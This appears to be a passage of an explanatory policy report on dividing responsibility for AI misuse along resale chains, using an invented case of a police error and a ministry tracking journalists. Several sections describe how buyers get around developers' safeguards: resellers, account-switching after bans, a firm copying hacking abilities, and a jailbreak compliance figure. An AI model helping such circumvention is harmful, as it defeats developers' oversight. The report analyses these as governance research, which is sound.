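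Qian objects that each new barrier creates a business in getting around it. Few sellers run the whole chain, so when a developer shuts one down, another can replace it within hours. Stricter identity checks also create demand for other people's identities, which criminals can reuse for fraud long afterwards. A congressional report supports part of the objection. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the report found that Chinese users kept their access through resellers and other intermediaries after American developers tightened their controls.

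Buyers of resold access pay about a seventh of the official price, which suggests that barriers aren't making illicit access valuable. If they were, buyers would pay more than the official price. Sellers can offer the discount largely because they use free credits, shared subscriptions and fraud. Checks that cut off those sources should make resale more expensive and drive away customers who buy only because it is cheap. They would do less to stop a well-funded company that can't buy Claude legally.

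Anthropic has had mixed success against such companies. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Safeguards worked better against Zhipu, another Chinese developer, which gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable because the safeguards spoiled its results. But Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's, which it considered less well protected.

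### Are authorised resellers any different?

None of this shows that authorised resellers swap models or sell conversations. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out documented channels such as Azure, and anonymous sellers have much less to lose than a company with a contract, a registered office and government customers. The rate of 11 failures in 24 therefore does not measure how often regional providers cheat.

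The technical opportunity is much the same, however, because any company that forwards requests through its own account can store them, hide who sent them, or pass them to a different model. In the invented chain, the provider could save money by sending the tax office's letters to a cheaper model while charging for the best one, and the tax office would probably not notice. Contracts and the fear of losing customers discourage this, and a ministry can also check each month by comparing the provider's answers with those of the developer's official service. The medical results suggest that this check should use questions from the ministry's own work as well as a fingerprinting program.

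Unauthorised sellers also weaken a developer's main remedy against a government. If the developer cuts off the police unit, officers could buy access to the same model from a seller that doesn't vet its customers. But they would be giving their informants' names to an unknown company that might sell that information, a risk that should deter a careful police force more than it deters a student.

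## How could the duties be divided?

Governments and developers can assign duties to the companies in an authorised chain, though they can do little about sellers who hide. Most proposals follow one of four principles: the duty falls on whoever has control, on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, on whoever profits, or on everyone involved.

Two harms in the invented chain show where these principles conflict. In one, police detain the wrong man because the model confused two transliterated names, a fault the developer had already found in testing. In the other, the interior ministry uses the model to track eleven journalists, and the model works correctly.

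### Duty follows control

One way to divide the duties is to make each company responsible for what it can change. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, which can make it less effective when users have no practical control over the risk. Blycha and colleagues propose registering who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did. Naming a downstream company as the system's owner would not by itself make that company responsible for layers it can't control.

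Reed and colleagues cite a stricter version by Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who think a party is accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. Under that standard, few parties in a resale chain would be accountable.

For the wrongful detention, the developer would be responsible for the confused names and the police for acting on them. Responsibility for the tracking depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer and the provider can both cut off the ministry, so both have a duty. If it runs on the ministry's own disconnected servers, neither can, and the duty falls almost entirely on the ministry. A developer could then escape its duty by selling the model in the form it controls least. To prevent this, defenders of the principle have to count the sale itself as something the developer controls.

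It can also be hard to tell who has control. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that many products combine several models and services. A provider could send half the ministry's requests to one developer's model and half to another's, so each developer would control only part of the tracking.

### Duty falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

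Economists usually start from Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, the party that can reduce expected harm at the least cost should be liable. If several parties can reduce it, a rule under which one of them bears none of the loss encourages that party to do too little.

People disagree about who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites studies that tend to identify the developer, especially where models act autonomously or the developer knows much more than the operator. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes the opposite view for securities law, because a broker that uses a general-purpose model has its own compliance team. Both could be right, since they are discussing different harms. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose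 AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns downstream companies the tasks for which they have much better information or capability than others.

The developer could have warned its customers about the confused names with almost no effort. The provider can notice the tracking more easily than the developer can, because it knows the interior ministry is a customer and can ask what the ministry is doing.

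The ministry could prevent the harm at the lowest cost by not tracking journalists, but liability won't deter a ministry that is immune from suit abroad and has little to fear from its own courts. In practice, liability has to fall on whichever party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost among those a court or regulator can reach. That may be the developer, even when the provider could prevent more harm at a lower cost.

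### Duty follows profit

This principle has fewer defenders. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) comes close to it, arguing that because developers release models partly to learn from how the public uses them, they owe a strong duty of care after release and quick compensation when someone gets hurt. The UN says in its commentary on business and human rights that people may see a company as complicit if it appears to benefit from another party's abuse, though this describes public opinion, not legal guilt.

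Suppose the agencies pay the provider $10 million a year, and the provider passes $2 million to the developer. If their costs are in the same proportion as the revenue each keeps, the provider would pay 80% of the compensation for either harm and the developer 20%. Victims would at least know whom to ask for money. But the split doesn't settle who should fix the names or question the ministry, and a developer that gave its weights away would owe nothing.

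### Everyone shares the duty

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company connected to a harm has some responsibility. A company that causes a harm should stop. A company that contributes to one should stop contributing and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongdoer's behaviour, to reduce any remaining harm. A company linked to a harm only through a customer or supplier should still try to prevent or reduce it. How far it should go depends on its leverage, how severe the abuse is, how crucial the relationship is to the company, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people.

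The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) applies these categories to AI. In one example, a company sells worker-monitoring software that can flag frequent complaints about the employer. A buyer that has reportedly been fined for union busting uses it to find and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because the product was likely to cause it, lacked safeguards and went to a customer with a bad record. If a university buys the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer suggested a high risk.

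A regional provider that built a phone-tracking tool and sold it to a ministry known for jailing journalists would be in much the same position as the seller in the union-busting example. A developer that supplied only the general-purpose model would probably just be linked to the harm. But the OECD says a linked company may become a contributor if it continues the relationship and does nothing. After the newspaper report of 1 March, neither the developer nor the provider could carry on as before and still claim to be only linked.

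The OECD guidance also directly addresses resale. After a product is resold, a company can still restrict services the system depends on, such as updates, customer support or servers. It can write duties into its contracts with sales partners, train them and tie their sales bonuses to responsible conduct. Ending the relationship is a last resort. Where local law conflicts with human rights standards, a company should negotiate its commitments before deployment and consider staying out of a country where it can't keep them.

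All of this is voluntary. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, welcomes the approach but says the OECD's text fails to identify many of AI's risks. Shared duties also let each company wait for another to act. The OECD says no company should shift its responsibility to others, but a provider and a developer could each believe that the other should question the ministry.

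| Principle | Wrong man detained | Journalists tracked, developer's servers | Journalists tracked, disconnected servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Developer for the fault; police for the detention | Ministry, plus the developer and provider, which can cut it off | Ministry; the developer only for its decision to sell |
| Cheapest prevention | Developer, by warning customers | Provider, by questioning its customer | Provider, before the sale |
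| Profit | Provider 80%, developer 20% | The same | The same, if the revenue split is the same |
| Shared | Police cause it; developer may contribute by keeping quiet | Ministry causes it; the companies are linked, and may contribute if they carry on | The same, but with little leverage after delivery |

The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) favoured a form of shared responsibility. They rated developers of general-purpose AI as most responsible, governments and regulators as nearly as responsible, and users as moderately responsible at most. That ranking works badly when the user is a government, because the interior ministry committing the abuse belongs to the group the experts wanted to supervise AI.

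Exporting states have duties too, but they don't always apply the same standards abroad as at home. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) criticised the EU's AI Act for letting companies export systems that the Act bans inside the EU.

### Why a provider may skip a worthwhile check

Suppose a check costs the regional provider $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1%. On average, it prevents $5 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying when everyone's costs are counted.

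The provider counts only its own costs. If 5% of such harms lead to a successful claim against it for the full loss, the check saves it $250,000 a year (5% of $5 million). The provider would still be $1.75 million a year worse off if it ran the check, so it doesn't run it. The claim rate would have to exceed 40% for the check to save the provider money, or 80% if courts awarded victims only half their losses.

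The 5% is an assumption, but a low rate is realistic for people harmed by a foreign government. A report to the UN Human Rights Council quotes a description of remedies in national laws as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile", and says cross-border cases are harder still. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives another reason for companies to do too little. When one company checks its systems carefully, others benefit from the tools and knowledge it produces, so even a company that paid for every harm might check less than it should.

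An uncapped indemnity, like the one in Anthropic's standard terms, doesn't fix this. The provider pays only after someone has won money from the developer, so the indemnity costs it nothing if victims can't sue the developer either. If 1% of harms led to a successful claim against the developer, the indemnity would add $50,000 a year to the value of the check, which is still far too little. A small provider also can't lose more than it has. If it would go bankrupt after paying $100 million, and 5% of claims against it succeed, it has reason to spend only $50,000 a year on the check.

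Larger damages could help in theory. If the provider had to pay ten times the loss in total, the same multiple as in WhatsApp's case against NSO, the check would save it $2.5 million a year, so the provider would buy it. But the award would be $5 billion, which few regional providers could pay.

Making the developer liable might not change much. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that pays for accidents at downstream companies. Safety spending can rise or fall, depending on the kind of costs involved. In one version, the developer recovers the cost through higher fees, and everyone spends as much on safety as before.

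Putting the duty only on the provider is also risky. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari built a model, described in Fast Company Middle East, in which a developer and a downstream company each decide how much to invest in safety and performance. In a version they posted in 2025, a weak safety minimum for the downstream company alone could make the product less safe, because the developer could do less and leave the rest to that company. Suitable minimums for both companies avoided the problem. This is a good reason to be wary of contracts that pass every duty to the downstream company, although the model doesn't measure the effects of any real law.

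A penalty that doesn't depend on a victim winning in court is more promising. Suppose losing its account with the developer would cost the provider $10 million. The provider would then be better off running the check if skipping it carried more than a 17.5% chance a year of losing the account. If the developer audited one provider in five each year and always caught a missing check, that chance would be 20%, provided the developer was willing to drop a paying partner.

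### Nine proposals

Each of these proposals would assign someone a specific task. Several are based on practices in arms exports, and some companies already follow a few voluntarily.

| Proposal | Who bears it | What it would catch | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use certificate | Agency signs; provider collects | Uses outside the stated purpose, if someone sees them | Disconnected servers; open weights |
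| Consent to retransfer | Provider asks; developer or exporting state decides | Agencies or countries added without approval | Copied or open weights |
| KYC passed down the chain | Every seller | Front companies, false names, sanctioned buyers | Every arrangement, if the abuser is a genuine ministry |
| Identifier for each end customer | Provider and other intermediaries | The agency behind suspicious traffic | Disconnected servers; sellers that mislabel customers |
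| Retesting after adaptation | Whoever adapts the model | Lost refusals and language errors | Open weights that the customer retrains itself |
| Logs held by a neutral party | Host supplies them; customers probably pay | Records that someone deleted or changed | Disconnected servers |
| Audit rights | Provider opens its books; developer pays for auditors | Skipped checks and false reports | The ministry's own premises; open weights |
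| Named incident contact | Every company and agency | Nothing alone, but it speeds up the response | Open weights from an unknown seller |
| Cloud company as gatekeeper | Cloud company | Abuse spread over several models or accounts | Servers that the cloud company doesn't run |

An end-use certificate would state what an agency wants the model for and what it promises not to do. A dishonest agency may sign one anyway, as the Swiss grenade case showed, but the certificate would still simplify the developer's case. If the interior ministry had promised in writing not to monitor journalists, the developer wouldn't have to argue about whether local law allowed the monitoring.

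Requiring consent for retransfers would address cases where a government buys one licence and shares it with every agency. Seeking consent for all 200 agencies would be slow and mostly pointless. The OECD suggests flagging high-risk sales for closer review without delaying the others. If 12 of the agencies handled policing, borders or intelligence, the provider could ask for consent for those 12 and report the rest. A transfer is hard to define when the ministry receives only the model's answers. A sensible rule would count giving another agency access as a transfer, whether or not any software moved.

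Banks have used know-your-customer checks for decades, so there is more experience with them. Ansari notes that they are easier to apply to companies renting computers for long training runs than to the huge number of small requests that a finished model receives. That is less of a problem here, because a provider's government customers are few and easy to identify. Checks also get weaker as they pass down a chain of sellers, which is a harder problem. BSR's *Developing Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Technology Sales Channels*, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise commissioned, lists long chains, unstable partners, pressure to sell and staff with no expertise in human rights as obstacles. If three sellers in a row each independently did a proper check 80% of the time, all three would do so only about half the time.

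An identifier for each end customer is probably the easiest of the nine to implement, since developers already accept such codes. In the earlier example, it was enough to identify one abusive agency among 200. If the provider used numbers instead of names, someone would have to check occasionally that it wasn't assigning several numbers to the same customer.

Retesting is the only proposal here that directly addresses the wrongful detention. A test in the local language with local names would probably have found the confusion before the police relied on the model. Whoever adapts the model should run the test, because different sets of harmless-looking training data can weaken a model's refusals by very different amounts. Retesting would have helped the journalists only if the testers had thought to ask the model to track someone.

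To help investigators after an incident, an independent body could keep logs of the ministry's requests for much longer than a developer's usual 30 days and open them only under agreed rules. But these logs would be a target for foreign intelligence services, and they would also contain the journalists' movements. The body could instead keep only a digital fingerprint of each day's log, while the log itself stayed in the country. Investigators could then tell whether someone had changed the log, but they couldn't use the fingerprint to recover the original or detect requests that the ministry had never logged.

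Audit rights make several of the other duties credible. The developer can't inspect a foreign ministry, but it can check whether the provider holds a certificate for each sensitive agency and whether the number of codes matches the number of paying customers. Anthropic already has the right to inspect partners' books and could extend it to cover safety.

Naming an incident contact takes little effort, and not having one can waste days. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends that downstream companies tell the model's supplier about incidents with a high impact on others. People outside the chain need a contact too, since outsiders exposed the abuse in all five spyware cases. B-Tech's *Access to Remedy and the Technology Sector*, from the UN human rights office, suggests that technology companies run their own complaint procedures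 and use them to remedy some harms. A journalist could then write to the developer without finding a lawyer, but she would need to know which developer's model was involved.

Cloud companies could act as gatekeepers for many developers at once. Lennart Heim and co-authors, whom Ansari cites, see four roles for them: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. A cloud company could notice if a ministry switched models each time a developer cut it off. But the company also earns money from the ministry, and in the Azure case Microsoft acted only after journalists published their story. The proposal would also give a handful of mostly American companies a say over how other governments work.

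### Sovereignty, privacy and cost

Governments object that a foreign company should not get to approve what a ministry does. The worry is a real one, because a US order in June 2026 cut foreigners off from two Claude models overnight. One reply is that governments have accepted similar conditions on weapons for decades. Another is to have an independent auditor, parliament or data protection authority in the buyer's country run the checks. That could work well where institutions are willing to challenge the police. Where they aren't, the developer has to choose between intrusive checks, weak checks and no sale.

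The privacy objection applies most strongly to reading users' requests. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run. Certificates, customer codes, retesting and incident contacts don't require reading requests, but they reveal less. A developer that relied on them alone could miss a ministry that used the model to track a few people without generating unusual traffic.

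Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that exposing software companies to ordinary injury lawsuits could bring a very productive industry to a halt. That argument applies more to broad liability than to particular checks. The $2 million check costs $10,000 per agency when spread over 200 agencies. A start-up with three government customers would find the same cost much harder to bear. The OECD accepts that small companies can do less and encourages them to pool the work.

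### Would governments switch to Chinese models?

Developers most readily object that a strict seller loses the customer. A ministry that dislikes the conditions can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on its own servers without outside oversight. Ansari cites Alexander, who thinks capable open models have made control through computing companies partly obsolete.

Governments and companies can switch AI suppliers, but neither of the following examples shows a government leaving because a seller asked what it was doing. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier versions had used American open models. Singapore wanted a model that handled the region's languages well. A study by researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers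 accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers, but most downloads are unrelated to government ministries.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Abu Dhabi signed new agreements with OpenAI in November, less than five months after the US government showed it could cut off foreign users of an American model. Qatar accepted continual monitoring in return for American chips, although chips are much harder to replace than models. In China, where strong open models are free, customers still pay unauthorised sellers for Claude, usually at a steep discount. But Zhipu switched to models it considered less well protected when Claude Fable's safeguards got in its way.

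The clearest case of a government clashing with a developer over its restrictions is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the Pentagon had other American suppliers to choose from. A ministry might likewise turn first to an American developer with looser restrictions, and then to a Chinese model. Rules that applied to every large American developer would remove the first option, but a single company's policy would not.

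A check can reduce misuse even if it drives some customers away. Suppose ten of a provider's government customers would misuse its model, and a check would stop half of those that stayed. If four left for an open model, the check would stop three of the remaining six. Seven would still misuse a model, compared with ten without the check and five if none had left.

The four might do more harm with the new model than with the old one, which this calculation leaves out. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Those models are now old, and the centre has an interest in promoting American AI, but a gap that large would matter. Harmless agencies might leave as well. If the hospital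 authority switched to avoid the paperwork, its patients could end up with a less reliable model without any abuse being prevented. That is a good reason to put the heavier duties on sales to the police and the interior ministry, and to ask very little of the hospital.
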